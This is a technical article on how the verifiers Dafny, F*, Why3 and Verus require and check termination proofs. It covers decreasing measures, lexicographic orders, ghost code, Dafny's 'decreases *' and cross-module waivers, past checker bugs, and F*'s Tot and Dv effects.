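# Termination checking and its opt-outs in Dafny, F*, Why3 and Verus

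## What a termination proof adds to a verified program

Program verification uses logical proof to show that a program meets its specification on every input, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. The programmer writes the specification as a contract, made up of preconditions, which must hold when a caller invokes a function, and postconditions, which must hold when the function returns. Loops also need an invariant, a condition that is true before the loop starts and after every pass, so it still holds when the loop ends.

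Dafny, F*, Why3 and Verus are auto-active verifiers. *AutoProof* (Tschannen, Furia and colleagues, 2015) places such tools between fully automatic and interactive ones. Users supply annotated code, and the back end, usually an SMT solver, does most of the proving. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data can be true. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. F* is a functional language whose types can express full specifications, Why3 is a platform that passes proof tasks to many external provers, and Verus checks Rust programs.

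Proving a function's postcondition does not by itself prove that the function returns. All four tools also require programmers to provide evidence of termination, unless they opt out.

### Partial and total correctness

These tools rest on the logic that Hoare (1969) introduced in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. Its notation joins a precondition, a program and a postcondition in a triple, and its rules are used to prove such triples. Hoare acknowledged that the rules give no basis for proving that a program terminates, so the postcondition is guaranteed only if it does. *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) gives the two definitions now in use. A program is partially correct if every terminating run that starts in a state satisfying the precondition ends in a state satisfying the postcondition. It is totally correct if it is partially correct and every run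 that starts in such a state terminates.

An extreme case shows how much room lies between them:

```
function answer() returns (r: int)
  ensures r == 42
{
  while true { }
}
```

Under partial correctness, this function meets its contract because the postcondition constrains only the runs that return, and no run returns. The proof is a mechanical application of Hoare's rule for loops. By that rule, if the body preserves an invariant whenever the loop condition holds, then after the loop the invariant holds and the condition is false. Here the invariant can be "true", which an empty body preserves. The loop condition is the constant `true`, so after the loop `true` is false, and any postcondition follows from that contradiction, including r = 42. The course text *Hoare Logic, Part I* includes a quiz question about an endless loop with the postcondition False, which is also a valid triple.

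Nobody writes `answer` by mistake, but Hoare's own worked example has the same hole. It divides x by y through repeated subtraction:

```
r := x; q := 0;
while y ≤ r do
  r := r − y; q := 1 + q
```

Hoare proved, assuming only that all variables are nonnegative integers, that x = r + y·q and r < y when the program ends. Apt and Olderog note that the program does not terminate when y = 0. The proof is still sound. When y = 0, the postcondition requires r < 0, which is impossible, so the theorem holds only because no such run finishes.

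### Floyd's method

In a 1949 talk that Apt and Olderog retell, Alan Turing asked the programmer to show that a program terminates by supplying a quantity that keeps decreasing and vanishes when the machine stops. Floyd (1967) generalized the idea in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*. After setting out a way to prove assertions about flowcharts, he conceded that his methods so far "offer no security against nonterminating loops". He then attached to each point of the flowchart an expression with values in a well-ordered set, in which no sequence can decrease forever. The prover shows that every command lowers the value. An infinite run would produce an infinite decreasing sequence, which is impossible, so the run must stop. This method proves termination, a property of the whole run, by reasoning about one step at a time.

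The expression is now called a termination measure, or variant. Current verifiers check it once per loop iteration or recursive call, and the order need only be well-founded, which means that it has no infinite descending chains. The natural numbers are well-founded under "less than", but the integers are not, because 0, −1, −2 and so on never ends. The positive fractions are not well-founded either, because 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on never ends, even though every term is above zero. A measure need not be a number. In F*, for example, the tail of a list counts as smaller than the list.

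For a loop with an integer measure, Apt and Olderog give a proof rule with three obligations:

1. The body preserves the invariant whenever the loop condition holds.
2. The body lowers the measure: if it equals z before a pass, it is less than z after it.
3. The invariant implies that the measure is at least zero.

Only the first of these belongs to partial correctness. Euclid's algorithm, in the version that finds a greatest common divisor by subtraction, shows all three at work:

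```
while x ≠ y {
  if x > y { x := x − y } else { y := y − x }
}
```

The measure is x + y. From (6, 4), where the sum is 10, the first pass leads to (2, 4), with sum 6, and the next to (2, 2), with sum 4, where the loop stops with the answer 2. For the general proof, the invariant is that x and y are both positive. If x is larger, x − y is still positive, so the invariant holds, and the sum drops by y, which is at least 1. The other branch is symmetric. The last obligation is to show that the measure is never negative, which holds because x and y are positive integers.

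This works only if both numbers are positive. From (6, 0), the loop subtracts zero from 6 forever and the sum stays at 6. From (6, −4), x climbs to 10, then 14, and the sum rises from 2 to 6 to 10. A programmer who tries to prove termination without the precondition therefore gets stuck on exactly the inputs that make the code loop forever. Apt and Olderog prove that Hoare's division loop terminates in the same way. They require y > 0 at the start, keep that fact in the invariant, and use the remainder r as the measure.

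### When one number is not enough

Some recursive functions have no obvious single number that falls at every call. The standard example is the Ackermann function, which Dafny's *Termination*, F*'s *Proofs of termination* and Verus' *Lexicographic decreases clauses* all use in their tutorials:

```
A(m, n) =
  if m = 0       then n + 1
  else if n = 0  then A(m − 1, 1)
  else                A(m − 1, A(m, n − 1))
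```

The pair (m, n) decreases in lexicographic order in all three recursive calls, although none of m, n and m + n decreases in all three. Lexicographic order compares two tuples by the first component in which they differ, so a call may keep m the same and lower n, or lower m and change n in any way.

To compute A(1, 1), the function first computes A(1, 0), which calls A(0, 1) and returns 2. It then makes the outer call, A(0, 2), which returns 3.

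| Call | Made by | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A(1, 0) | A(1, 1) | stays at 1 | falls from 1 to 0 |
| A(0, 1) | A(1, 0) | falls from 1 to 0 | rises from 0 to 1 |
| A(0, 2) | A(1, 1) | falls from 1 to 0 | rises from 1 to 2 |

Each call's pair is compared with its caller's. A(0, 2) happens later than A(0, 1) and has the larger pair, but this is allowed because neither calls the other. Termination requires that no chain of nested calls go on forever, and the order guarantees this. The first component, a natural number, can decrease only finitely many times. Between two such decreases, the second can decrease only finitely many times, however much it increased before. Since each call makes at most two further calls, the whole tree of calls is finite.

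The termination proof for Ackermann doesn't require any information about the value of the inner call, because m decreases in the outer call regardless. Some other nested recursions do require it. *Deductive Program Verification with Why3* (Filliâtre, 2013) gives the example of John McCarthy's 91 function, which returns n − 10 for n above 100 and f(f(n + 11)) otherwise. The measure 100 − n decreases in the inner call because the argument is larger by 11. The outer call's argument is the result of the inner call, so the proof fails without information about that result. Filliâtre adds a postcondition that f returns 91 for n up to 100 and n − 10 above it, which makes it possible to prove termination for both calls. A termination proof can therefore depend on part of the functional specification, so a programmer cannot always do the two separately.

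A termination proof also gives no useful bound on running time. A(4, 2) is 2^65536 − 3, a number of 19,729 digits, and no computer will finish calculating it by following the definition above. Hoare listed limits on storage, numeric range and running time among the reasons a program might fail to finish. A decreasing measure rules out endless loops and recursion, but a program can still run into those limits.

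### Keeping the logic consistent

Verifiers require termination for two separate reasons. The first is to ensure that a function returns to its caller. The second applies to functions that are never executed.

Specifications often need functions of their own, such as one that gives the sum of the numbers up to n, so that a postcondition can refer to it. The verifier treats the definition of such a function as an equation that is true for every argument. Verus' *Recursive functions, decreases, fuel*, a chapter of the tool's guide, shows what a careless definition would do:

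bogus(n) = bogus(n) + 1

Setting n to 3 and subtracting `bogus(3)` from both sides of the defining equation gives 0 = 1. With that as a fact, the solver can prove every claim in the program, including false claims about unrelated functions that always return. Requiring a decreasing measure rules out the definition, because the recursive call has the same argument as its caller, so any expression in n has the same value in both calls.

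F* has an equivalent example in a different form. A type can stand for a proposition, and a value of that type is a proof of it. A function that takes a trivial argument, calls itself with that argument and has the result type False would count as a proof of False.

This is far worse than the endless loop in `answer`. A verifier that checks only partial correctness lets a caller of `answer` assume r = 42 after the call. The assumption is worthless, but no run contradicts it because execution never reaches the code after the call. An inconsistent definition, however, can be used to prove false claims about code that does run.

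### Ghost code and executable code

The two cases differ in whether the code runs. Ghost code serves only specifications and proofs, and the compiler erases it. The remaining code is executable. Verus divides ghost code into spec functions and proof functions, and calls executable code exec.

*The Spirit of Ghost Code* (Filliâtre, Gondelman and Paskevich, 2016) illustrates the division between regular and ghost code with a function that computes Fibonacci numbers from two running values, a and b. To prove the function correct, it helps to know that a and b are the k-th Fibonacci number and the next one, so the programmer adds k as an extra argument and increases it by one at each call. The result doesn't depend on k, so the compiler can remove k after verification and recover the original program. For this removal to be safe, ghost code may read regular data but must not change it or alter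 the control flow of regular code, and regular code must not read ghost data.

Ghost code must also terminate. Otherwise, as Filliâtre and colleagues point out, a programmer could give a ghost expression an arbitrary postcondition and prove anything about the program around it. Suppose someone calls a version of `answer` with the postcondition 0 = 1. In executable code, the program hangs at the call and never reaches the lines whose proof relies on 0 = 1. If the call is ghost code, the compiler deletes it and the program runs those lines, which may index outside an array or return a wrong result even though they passed verification.

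Both ghost code and regular code can call functions, so a verifier must track which functions ghost code may call. In the small language that Filliâtre and colleagues define, a function's type carries a mark if a call might diverge (run forever) or modify regular memory, and ghost code cannot call a function with that mark. This kind of mark is called an effect. Even where divergence is acceptable, opting a function out of termination checking means that proofs can no longer use it.

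All four tools enforce termination where the consistency of the logic depends on it. Dafny, for instance, lets programmers waive the check for a loop only if the loop is not ghost. The tools differ on executable code, because divergence there leaves the logic intact and the user loses only the assurance of an answer. Giving up that assurance can be reasonable. Floyd observed that some programs, such as a search for proofs in an undecidable theory, cannot be guaranteed to terminate without a fundamental loss of power. Dafny still requires a proof for executable code unless the programmer waives it. Verus also asks for a measure by default, but Verus' *Lightweight termination checking* describes that check as a lint, a warning aid that gives no complete guarantee, because it assumes that every function the code calls will return.

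## Dafny: decreases clauses and the star that waives them

Dafny checks that loops and recursion terminate in the same way. The programmer gives a termination measure in a `decreases` clause, or lets Dafny guess one, and the verifier proves that the measure gets smaller at each step. To waive the proof, the programmer writes `decreases *`. Dafny accepts this star only on some executable code, and then requires it on every caller too. A separate waiver, for object-oriented code split across modules, requires no annotation on callers.

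Dafny's termination rules depend on the kind of routine. A method is a sequence of statements that may change memory, and the verifier uses only its contract when checking calls to it. A function is an expression without side effects, and the verifier can use its definition as an equation in proofs. Either can be executable or ghost. A lemma is a ghost method whose postcondition states a fact and whose body proves it.

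### The check on a loop

Dafny checks one arbitrary pass through the loop. It records the measure at the top and follows the body to the back edge, where control returns to the top. There it must prove that the invariant holds again and that the measure is smaller than the recorded value.

A path that leaves the loop through `break` or `return` owes no decrease, since it starts no further pass.

An integer measure also needs a floor, but Dafny is a little more lenient about it than the textbook rule, under which the measure never falls below zero. Dafny's termination tutorial gives this example:

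```
var i, n := 0, 11;
while i < n
  decreases n - i
{
  i := i + 5;
}
```

The measure starts at 11 and falls to 6, 1 and −4. Dafny allows the last value because the loop condition is false by then, and the measure must be non-negative only at the start of an iteration.

Loops over linked structures need more help. Dafny's development manual includes a competition problem in which a method searches a linked list for the first zero. The loop moves a pointer `jj` from node to node, and neither the pointer nor the loop condition contains a number that falls. The solution stores in each node a ghost sequence, `List`, of the values from that node to the end. The loop counts its steps in `i` and uses this measure:

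```
decreases |ll.List| - i
```

Here `ll` is the first node and the bars denote length. The invariant is that `i` plus the length of the remaining list equals the length of the whole list, so the measure is the number of nodes remaining. For the list 8, 0, 5, 0, the measure starts at 4 and has dropped to 3 when the search stops at the first zero. The proof depends on a precondition that the ghost sequences match the real nodes. A cyclic list cannot satisfy this precondition, because Dafny's sequences are finite and each node's sequence must be one longer than its successor's.

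### The check on a recursive call

At a recursive call, Dafny requires the callee's measure, evaluated with the call's arguments, to be smaller than the caller's measure was on entry. The factorial function has the measure `n` and calls `fac(n-1)` only when `n` is not zero, so Dafny checks that n − 1 is smaller than n.

"Smaller" has a fixed meaning for each type, which the programmer cannot replace:

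| Type | When a value counts as smaller | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean | false is below true | false, true |
| Integer | it is lower, and the larger value is not negative | 78, 102 |
| Real | it is lower by at least 1, and the larger value is not negative | 1.5, 2.5 |
| Set | it is a proper subset | {2, 5}, {2, 3, 5} |
| Sequence | it is a shorter piece of the other sequence | `s[1..]`, `s` |
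| Inductive datatype | it is a component of the other value | a list's tail, the list |
| Reference | it is null and the other is an object | null, a node |

The rule for reals excludes endless descents such as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. The rule for sets depends on membership, so {7} is not smaller than {2, 3, 5} although it has fewer elements. To compare sets by size, a programmer can use `|s|` as the measure. This measure also works for sequences, which the tutorial says are ordered by length.

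Dafny can compare some values of different types. In an example from its reference manual, `s` is a nonempty sequence of datatype values, and the element `s[0]` is smaller than `s`. This is useful for trees whose nodes hold a sequence of children, because a function can recurse from a node to that sequence and then to one child.

Since version 4.7.0, a programmer can also test the order inside a program with the `decreases to` expression. According to the release notes on the package tracker Ecosyste.ms, asserting this expression is equivalent to Dafny's internal check. An assertion such as `assert 102 decreases to 78;` can therefore help locate the component where a longer proof fails.

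### Tuples of different length

Dafny compares measures with several components in lexicographic order. Mutually recursive routines often have measures of different lengths, so one can end before the comparison is decided. To handle this, Dafny appends a hidden component to each measure, written ⊤ and called "top", which is larger than any value a program can compute.

An example from the manual, with the names changed, has two methods that call each other:

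```
method Ping(n: nat)
  decreases n
{ Pong(n); }

method Pong(n: nat)
  decreases n, 0
{ if n > 0 { Ping(n - 1); } }
```

If both had `decreases n`, the call from `Ping(n)` to `Pong(n)` would fail the termination check, because n stays the same. As written, the full tuples are (n, ⊤) for `Ping` and (n, 0, ⊤) for `Pong`. The call to `Pong` decreases because n is equal and 0 is below ⊤, and the call back to `Ping` decreases because it lowers n. So if one tuple is a prefix of another before ⊤ is added, the longer one is smaller, which is the opposite of dictionary order, where "car" comes before "card".

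The constant 0 in this clause does not need to shrink, because Dafny compares one routine's tuple with another's. Any other value would work in place of 0, since every such value is below ⊤.

The hidden component can also do something that no written expression could. In another of the manual's examples, `Outer(x)` picks an arbitrary natural number y and calls `Inner(x, y)`. `Inner` counts y down to zero, then calls `Outer(x-1)`. The two behave like nested loops, and y has no upper bound that `Outer` could mention in its measure. With `decreases x` and `decreases x, y`, every call still passes:

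| Call | Caller's tuple | Callee's tuple | Why it is smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Outer(x)` to `Inner(x, y)` | (x, ⊤) | (x, y, ⊤) | y is below ⊤ |
| `Inner(x, y)` to `Inner(x, y-1)` | (x, y, ⊤) | (x, y − 1, ⊤) | y falls |
| `Inner(x, 0)` to `Outer(x-1)` | (x, 0, ⊤) | (x − 1, ⊤) | x falls |

### The measures Dafny guesses

Most Dafny code contains few `decreases` clauses, because the verifier supplies one where the programmer does not. Dafny guesses a loop's measure from the loop condition. For a condition of the form `A < B`, it tries `B - A`. Version 3.1.0 extended the guesses to sets, multisets and sequences, so a loop with the condition `s != {}` gets the measure `s`. If the body removes an element from `s` on each pass, the loop needs no explicit `decreases` clause.

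For a function or method, the guess is usually the list of parameters in the order of their declaration. This covers factorial, Fibonacci, Ackermann and the `Outer` and `Inner` pair. It fails when a parameter counts upward:

```
function SumFrom(a: seq<int>, i: nat): int
  requires i <= |a|
  decreases |a| - i
{
  if i == |a| then 0 else a[i] + SumFrom(a, i + 1)
}
```

Without the clause, Dafny would guess the measure, compare (a, i + 1) with (a, i), and find an increase. A wrong guess leads to an error message but never lets a nonterminating program through, because Dafny has to prove that the guessed measure decreases, just as it does for a written clause.

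Functions that read mutable memory get a longer guess. Such a function must have a `reads` clause, which lists the objects whose fields it may read, and Dafny puts the set of those objects in front of the parameters. The linked list from the search problem shows why. Its validity predicate, cut down to the parts that matter here, is:

```
ghost predicate Valid()
  reads this, Repr
{
  this in Repr &&
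  (next != null ==>
    next in Repr && next.Repr <= Repr &&
    this !in next.Repr && next.Valid())
}
```

`Repr` is a ghost field holding the set of nodes from this one to the end of the list. `Valid` has no parameter apart from the node it is called on, and one node is never smaller than another, so Dafny cannot prove termination from the parameters alone. It can with the `reads` set, which is `this` together with `Repr` for the caller and `next` together with `next.Repr` for the callee. The conditions before the call make the callee's set a subset of the caller's. The subset is proper because it lacks `this`. `next.Repr` excludes `this`, and `next` cannot be the same node as `this`, since `next.Repr` would then contain `this`.

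The parameters still matter when the `reads` set stays the same. The manual's `SeqSum` function adds up the contents of a sequence of cells and recurses on `s[1..]`. If the first cell occurs again later in the sequence, dropping it leaves the set of cells unchanged. Dafny then compares the next component, the sequence itself, which is shorter.

Methods get no such help from a `reads` clause. The Dafny wiki page *Proving termination by decreasing Repr* describes a class that wraps a counter, prints a line and passes each request to the inner counter. Dafny reports "cannot prove termination; try supplying a decreases clause" at the inner call. The error is reasonable because the inner counter could be another wrapper, and two wrappers could contain each other. The page's solution is to give each object a `Repr` set, require the inner object's set to be a proper subset of the outer one's, and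 use `Repr` as the measure.

### How Dafny groups recursive routines

A measure would be tedious if every call had to lower it, including calls to routines with which the caller shares no recursion. Dafny avoids this by adding two more hidden components at the front. The full measure has the form

(module position, call-graph level, the programmer's components, ⊤).

A module's position is higher than that of every module it imports or contains, so a call into another module always lowers the first component.

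Within a module, Dafny builds a call graph and groups routines that can reach one another. A routine that calls nothing is at the lowest level. All members of a recursive group share one level, which is above the level of anything else they call. A call from a method to a helper outside its group therefore lowers the second component, whatever the arguments are.

The programmer's components matter only for calls within a recursive group. The tutorial's parity predicates form such a group, because `even(n)` calls `odd(n-1)` and `odd(n)` calls `even(n-1)`. Their module and level are the same, so Dafny compares n − 1 with n. The scheme relies on each call running the routine that Dafny finds in the text, or one no higher in the order. Object-oriented calls can violate this condition.

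### Waiving the proof with `decreases *`

The endless loop that promises 42 looks like this as a Dafny method:

```
method Answer() returns (r: int)
  ensures r == 42
{
  r := 0;
  while true { }
  // error: cannot prove termination
}
```

Dafny does not complain about the postcondition, which holds vacuously although `r` is 0 throughout. The termination check is the only one that fails, and the star removes it:

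```
method Answer() returns (r: int)
  ensures r == 42
  decreases *
{
  r := 0;
  while true
    decreases *
  { }
}
```

This version verifies, but only with both stars. With a star on the loop alone, Dafny reports a different error, because a method that contains a possibly endless loop must itself be marked as possibly non-terminating. Dafny also rejects clauses that combine the star with other expressions, such as `decreases n, *`, so a programmer cannot prove part of a measure and waive the rest.

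The same requirement applies to callers:

```
method Caller()
  decreases *
{
  var x := Answer();
  assert x == 42;    // accepted
  assert x == 43;    // rejected
}
```

`Caller` can use the postcondition and whatever follows from it, as with a method that terminates. The second assertion fails because Dafny checks callers using only the contract, which specifies 42. If the postcondition of `Answer` were `false`, Dafny would accept both assertions and any others after the call. No false assertion would execute in either case, but Dafny does not guarantee that the lines after the call run at all, which matters if one of them closes a file or releases a lock.

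Dafny rejects `Caller` if it omits its star, and the same rule applies to every method further up the call chain, including `Main` if the chain reaches it. A method's declaration therefore shows whether the method contains or reaches a starred loop or method. The star means that the method might not terminate, though it may still terminate on a given input. In the tutorial's example, the method `hail` takes a natural number N. While the number is above 1, a loop halves it if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds one. Both the method and the loop carry the star.

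The claim that this loop ends for every N is the Collatz conjecture, an open problem. From the loop condition `1 < n`, Dafny would infer the termination measure `n - 1`, which fails when n is 3 because n then rises to 10. A call to `hail(1)` returns at once, but its caller still needs `decreases *`.

A programmer who wants to keep the star out of the callers has to change the method so that it does terminate, for example with a limit on the number of steps:

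```
method hailUpTo(N: nat, limit: nat) returns (finished: bool)
{
  var n, steps := N, 0;
  while 1 < n && steps < limit
    decreases limit - steps
  {
    if n % 2 == 0 { n := n / 2; } else { n := 3 * n + 1; }
    steps := steps + 1;
  }
  finished := n <= 1;
}
```

The result now shows whether the sequence reached 1 within the limit. Callers can rely on the call returning, but they have to handle a "not finished" result.

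### Why functions and lemmas cannot have the star

Dafny bars the star from functions, ghost methods and lemmas. The compiler erases ghost calls, so an endless one would not stop the program from running code that relies on it. A lemma that calls itself shows what the ban prevents:

```
lemma Bad()
  ensures false
{
  Bad();
}
```

If Dafny accepted the recursive call, the call would supply `false`, which is what the lemma has to prove. Caller and callee have the same module, the same level and no parameters, so their measures are equal and the termination check fails. A star would waive the check and allow this circular argument. The release notes list "Disallow decreases * on ghost methods" among the fixes in version 3.1.0, which implies that earlier versions accepted the star on at least some ghost methods.

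The ban on functions covers executable ones as well. Leino (2016), in *Well-founded Functions and Extreme Predicates in Dafny*, calls a recursive function well defined if each recursive call corresponds to a decrease in some well-founded order. Dafny uses a function's definition in proofs whether or not the function is executable, so a divergent definition could make the logic inconsistent. Executable code that may run forever has to go in a method, whose body Dafny doesn't use when verifying callers.

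Some Dafny proofs look like exceptions to this. The manual has a lemma about `Up(n)`, the infinite stream n, n + 1, n + 2 and so on, which says that all its elements are positive if n is:

```
greatest lemma UpPosLemma(n: int)
  requires n > 0
  ensures Pos(Up(n))
{
  UpPosLemma(n+1);
}
```

The argument grows with each call and there is no base case. Because the declaration uses `greatest lemma`, Dafny rewrites it before checking anything. Dafny adds a hidden natural number, `_k`, for the length of a prefix of the stream, and puts `_k` at the front of the measure. The recursive call receives `_k - 1`, and the body runs only if `_k` is not zero. Dafny then proves that the rewritten lemma terminates and holds for every finite prefix, which implies the claim about the whole stream.

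### Traits implemented in another module

A trait is Dafny's version of an interface: it declares methods that classes implement. A call through a trait runs the implementation that belongs to the object at hand, which the caller may not know. This is dynamic dispatch, and it can defeat the module order. Dafny's FAQ demonstrates this with a short program, given here with other names:

```
module Library {
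  trait {:termination false} Job {
    method Run()
  }
  class Runner {
    static method Start(job: Job) { job.Run(); }
  }
}
module App {
  import opened Library
  class Repeater extends Job {
    method Run() { Runner.Start(this); }
  }
}
```

If anyone calls `Run` on a `Repeater` object, `Run` calls `Start`, which calls `Run` on the same object, and so on without end. Yet each call appears to go down in Dafny's order:

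| Call | Decrease that Dafny sees | Code that runs |
|---|---|---|
| `Repeater.Run` to `Runner.Start` | from `App` to the lower module `Library` | `Runner.Start` |
| `Runner.Start` to `Job.Run` | from a caller to a method that calls nothing | `Repeater.Run`, back in `App` |

The mistake is in the second row, where Dafny ranks `Job.Run` by its declaration in `Library`, but the call runs an implementation in a higher module that `Library` does not import.

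According to the FAQ, Dafny's designers settled the rules for `decreases` before the language had dynamic dispatch. When they added it, they preserved soundness with what the FAQ calls a "draconian restriction", which lets a class extend a trait only within the trait's own module. This rules out the common practice of putting a trait in a library for others to implement, so Dafny offers two ways around it. Whoever writes the trait can mark it `{:termination false}`, as above, or whoever writes the class can mark the class `@AssumeCrossModuleTermination`.

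The class annotation is newer than the trait attribute. An earlier version of the answer in Dafny's FAQ covers only the attribute, which lets a library's author waive the check for every user. The current advice is to leave the trait unmarked and annotate each implementing class in another module, so that users of the library learn of the unsoundness and accept it themselves. The annotation does not appear in the release notes up to version 4.11.0, and older installations may support only the attribute.

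Neither waiver propagates to callers. In the example, `Start` and `Run` have no star, so a method that calls them needs none, and its declaration looks like that of a method Dafny has proved to terminate. The waiver is therefore riskier for callers than `decreases *`, although it usually hides no nontermination. Even a class whose `Run` only prints a line needs the annotation, as `Repeater` does. The programmer has to check by hand that no implementation calls itself, directly or indirectly, or that something shrinks each time it does. `dafny audit` helps find the places to check.

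The FAQ's example uses an ordinary method, so the result is a call that never returns. The same cycle of lemmas would be a circular proof, like `Bad` but split across two modules. The FAQ does not limit either waiver to executable code, so a trait that declares lemmas or functions needs more caution than one that declares only executable methods.

### Iterators

An iterator is a routine that produces values one at a time and pauses after each. Dafny turns it into a class with a method `MoveNext`, which resumes the body and runs it to the next `yield` statement. The iterator's `decreases` clause supplies the measure for `MoveNext` and guards against infinite recursion, for example when an iterator creates another instance of itself and calls `MoveNext` on it.

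The measure does not limit how many values the iterator produces, so a loop that calls `MoveNext` until nothing is left needs its own measure. If the iterator's contract guarantees at most ten values, the loop can use ten minus the number received so far. Without such a bound, the loop needs a star, and so do the enclosing method and its callers. The reference manual's rule for the star covers only loops and compiled methods, not iterators.

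### Functions stored as values

Dafny programs can pass functions as arguments and store them in variables. A call through a variable does not identify its callee, so Dafny has no `decreases` clause to compare at that point. It has to prevent endless recursion in another way.

In Dafny, a recursive function cannot pass itself by name to another function. For example, a function `Size` that computes the size of a tree cannot pass `Size` to a `Map` function that applies it to each child. It must pass a function expression such as `c => Size(c)`. This shows the recursive call and its argument, so the verifier can require a proof that `c` is smaller than the tree.

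Recursion can also arise without any function that calls itself by name. Suppose that a datatype `D` could hold a function from `D` to integers in a field `f`:

```
datatype D = Wrap(f: D -> int)
function Self(d: D): int { d.f(d) }
```

`Self(Wrap(Self))` would run forever, because it applies the stored function, which is `Self`, to the same argument again. Dafny rejects the datatype because `D` would need a value for every function from `D` to integers, and there are always more such functions than values of `D`. Version 3.2.0 fixed what its release notes call a soundness issue with types that, like this one, were not "cardinality-preserving".

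Recursion can also arise through mutable memory. A program can create an object with a function-valued field and store in that field a function whose body reads the field and calls the function stored there. If that is the same function, the recursion never ends. This requires the function to read the heap, where objects are stored, and Dafny's types show whether it may. A function of type `int ~> int` can read the heap, but one of type `int -> int` cannot, so it cannot call itself this way.

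The manual's section on `decreases` adds no rule for functions of the second type. It covers recursive and mutually recursive calls to functions and methods, which Dafny finds in the call graph. A call through a field still requires proof that the stored function accepts the argument and reads only permitted objects. Those conditions can block such a program, but they don't establish a decreasing measure. Dafny's function types also have no label for divergence, so if an endless call did get through, the function's type would not show it to callers. Code that depends on a guaranteed return is safer with `->` functions in its mutable fields.

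### Faults in the checker

All these guarantees hold only if Dafny implements its own rules correctly, and some versions did not. Version 3.8.0 corrected how termination checks compare bitvectors, which are fixed-width binary numbers. Version 4.5.0 fixed the termination check on overriding methods for certain non-class types that implement a trait. That check requires an implementation's measure to be no larger than the one the trait declares.

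A more serious bug let two functions through that always call each other. Their `decreases` clauses mentioned the functions themselves. A pair of this shape shows how that can deceive a checker:

```
function F(n: nat): nat
  decreases F(n)
{ 1 + G(n) }

function G(n: nat): nat
  decreases G(n)
{ 1 + F(n) }
```

If the verifier may use the two definitions while it checks the measures, both calls appear to decrease. `G(n)` is less than `F(n)`, because `F(n)` is `G(n)` plus one, and by the other definition `F(n)` is less than `G(n)`. This proof is circular, because the equations are legitimate only if the functions terminate, which the proof is supposed to establish. Together the definitions give `F(n) = F(n) + 2`, so the bug could make the logic inconsistent as well as allow a call that never returns.

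The fault was a regression caused by a change to the verifier's assumptions about permitted function calls. The change let the termination check use the callee's `decreases` clause in a way it previously could not. The release notes for versions 4.9.1 to 4.11.0 list no repair that clearly matches, so the developers may have caught the bug between releases, or it may still have been present in 4.11.0. In any version, a `decreases` clause is safer if it mentions no function from the recursive group whose termination it is used to prove.

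## F*: total functions and the Dv effect

In Dafny, a method that may run forever has a star in its contract. F* records this in the function's type, which includes an effect as well as a result type. A function with the effect `Tot` always returns, and one with the effect `Dv` may diverge. A programmer can write `Dv` to skip the termination proof, but the type checker then prevents code that must terminate from calling the function. If the programmer gives a result type without an effect, F* assumes `Tot`.

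F* is a functional language, so most repetition takes the form of recursion, and the termination check applies to recursive calls.

### The order on values

F* compares measures with one built-in order, written `<<` and read "precedes". A natural number precedes every larger one. A component of an inductive value precedes the whole value, so the tail of a list precedes the list. If the component is a function, every result of applying it also precedes the whole. This last rule covers trees with infinitely many branches:

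```
noeq type tree =
  | Leaf : tree
  | Node : (nat -> tree) -> tree

let rec depth0 (t:tree)
  : Tot nat (decreases t)
  = match t with
    | Leaf -> 0
    | Node child -> 1 + depth0 (child 0)
```

Each `Node` holds a function that returns its n-th child. The recursive call is allowed because `child 0` precedes `t`. (`noeq` tells F* not to derive an equality test, which values containing functions lack.)

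Negative integers are outside the order, so F* is stricter than Dafny here. The Dafny loop whose measure falls from 11 to 6, 1 and −4 looks like this as an F* function:

```
let rec skip (i:nat)
  : Tot nat (decreases (11 - i))
  = if i < 11 then skip (i + 5) else i
```

F* rejects it because −4 does not precede 1. F* accepts the measure `if i < 11 then 11 - i else 0`, which ends at 0 instead.

Without a `decreases` clause, F* compares all the non-function arguments lexicographically, from left to right. For the Ackermann function with `m` before `n`, this gives the right measure, `%[m; n]`. If the programmer declares `n` first, the default becomes `%[n; m]` and fails because the call from (0, m) to (1, m − 1) raises `n`, so the programmer has to write the clause.

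In *Dependent Types and Multi-Monadic Effects in F\**, Swamy, Hriţcu and colleagues describe how to encode a custom well-founded order for the rare function that `<<` does not suit. They seldom needed this encoding in their own code.

### How "smaller" becomes a type

A refinement type attaches a condition to an ordinary type. For example, `x:int{x >= 0}` contains the integers that are at least zero, and F* defines `nat` this way. F* uses the same device to check termination. Take the length of a list:

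```
let rec size #a (xs:list a)
  : Tot nat (decreases xs)
  = match xs with
    | [] -> 0
    | _ :: rest -> 1 + size rest
```

While F* checks the body, it gives `size` a narrower type than the one callers will see:

```
#a:Type -> m:list a{m << xs} -> nat
```

Inside its body, `size` accepts only lists that precede the current argument `xs`. At the call `size rest`, F* must prove that `rest` has the type `m:list a{m << xs}`, which means proving `rest << xs`. It sends this formula to the solver, along with the fact from the pattern match that `rest` is the tail of `xs`.

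A failed termination proof therefore appears as an ordinary type error. Swamy, Hriţcu and colleagues, in *Semantic Purity and Effects Reunited in F*, an early 2015 draft, show one for quicksort, which takes the first element as a pivot, splits the rest into `lo` and `hi`, and sorts each part:

```
expected type lo:list a{%[length lo] << %[length l]};
got type (list a)
```

The measure is the length of the list, because `lo` is a newly built list and need not be a component of `l`. For example, when `l` is [2; 1; 3; 0], `lo` is [1; 0]. The library function `partition` splits the list, but its type guarantees only a pair of lists, so the solver cannot prove that `lo` is shorter than `l`. Swamy and colleagues add a lemma that the lengths of the two parts sum to the length of `partition`'s input. That input is `l` without its pivot, so both parts are shorter than `l`. An annotation on the lemma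 makes the solver apply it wherever `partition f l` occurs.

Termination can also depend on a precondition. F*'s *Primitive Effect Refinements* defines factorial on all integers, in nearly this form:

```
let rec fact (n:int)
  : Pure int (requires n >= 0)
             (ensures fun r -> r >= 1)
  = if n <> 0 then n * fact (n - 1) else 1
```

`Pure` is `Tot` with a precondition and a postcondition. A "total" function in F* is total only on the arguments that its type admits. For example, a function that counts down to zero would run forever on −1, but if its type requires a nonnegative argument, F* rejects any call whose argument it cannot prove to be nonnegative.

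Lemmas are `Pure` computations too. A recursive lemma is a proof by induction, and the guard on its name restricts the induction hypothesis to smaller cases.

### Mutual recursion

F* checks mutually recursive functions as a group. When a function calls any function in its group, including itself, the callee's measure must be smaller than the caller's. Calls to functions defined earlier need no comparison, since an earlier definition cannot call a later one by name. Dafny needs its hidden call-graph levels to handle such calls.

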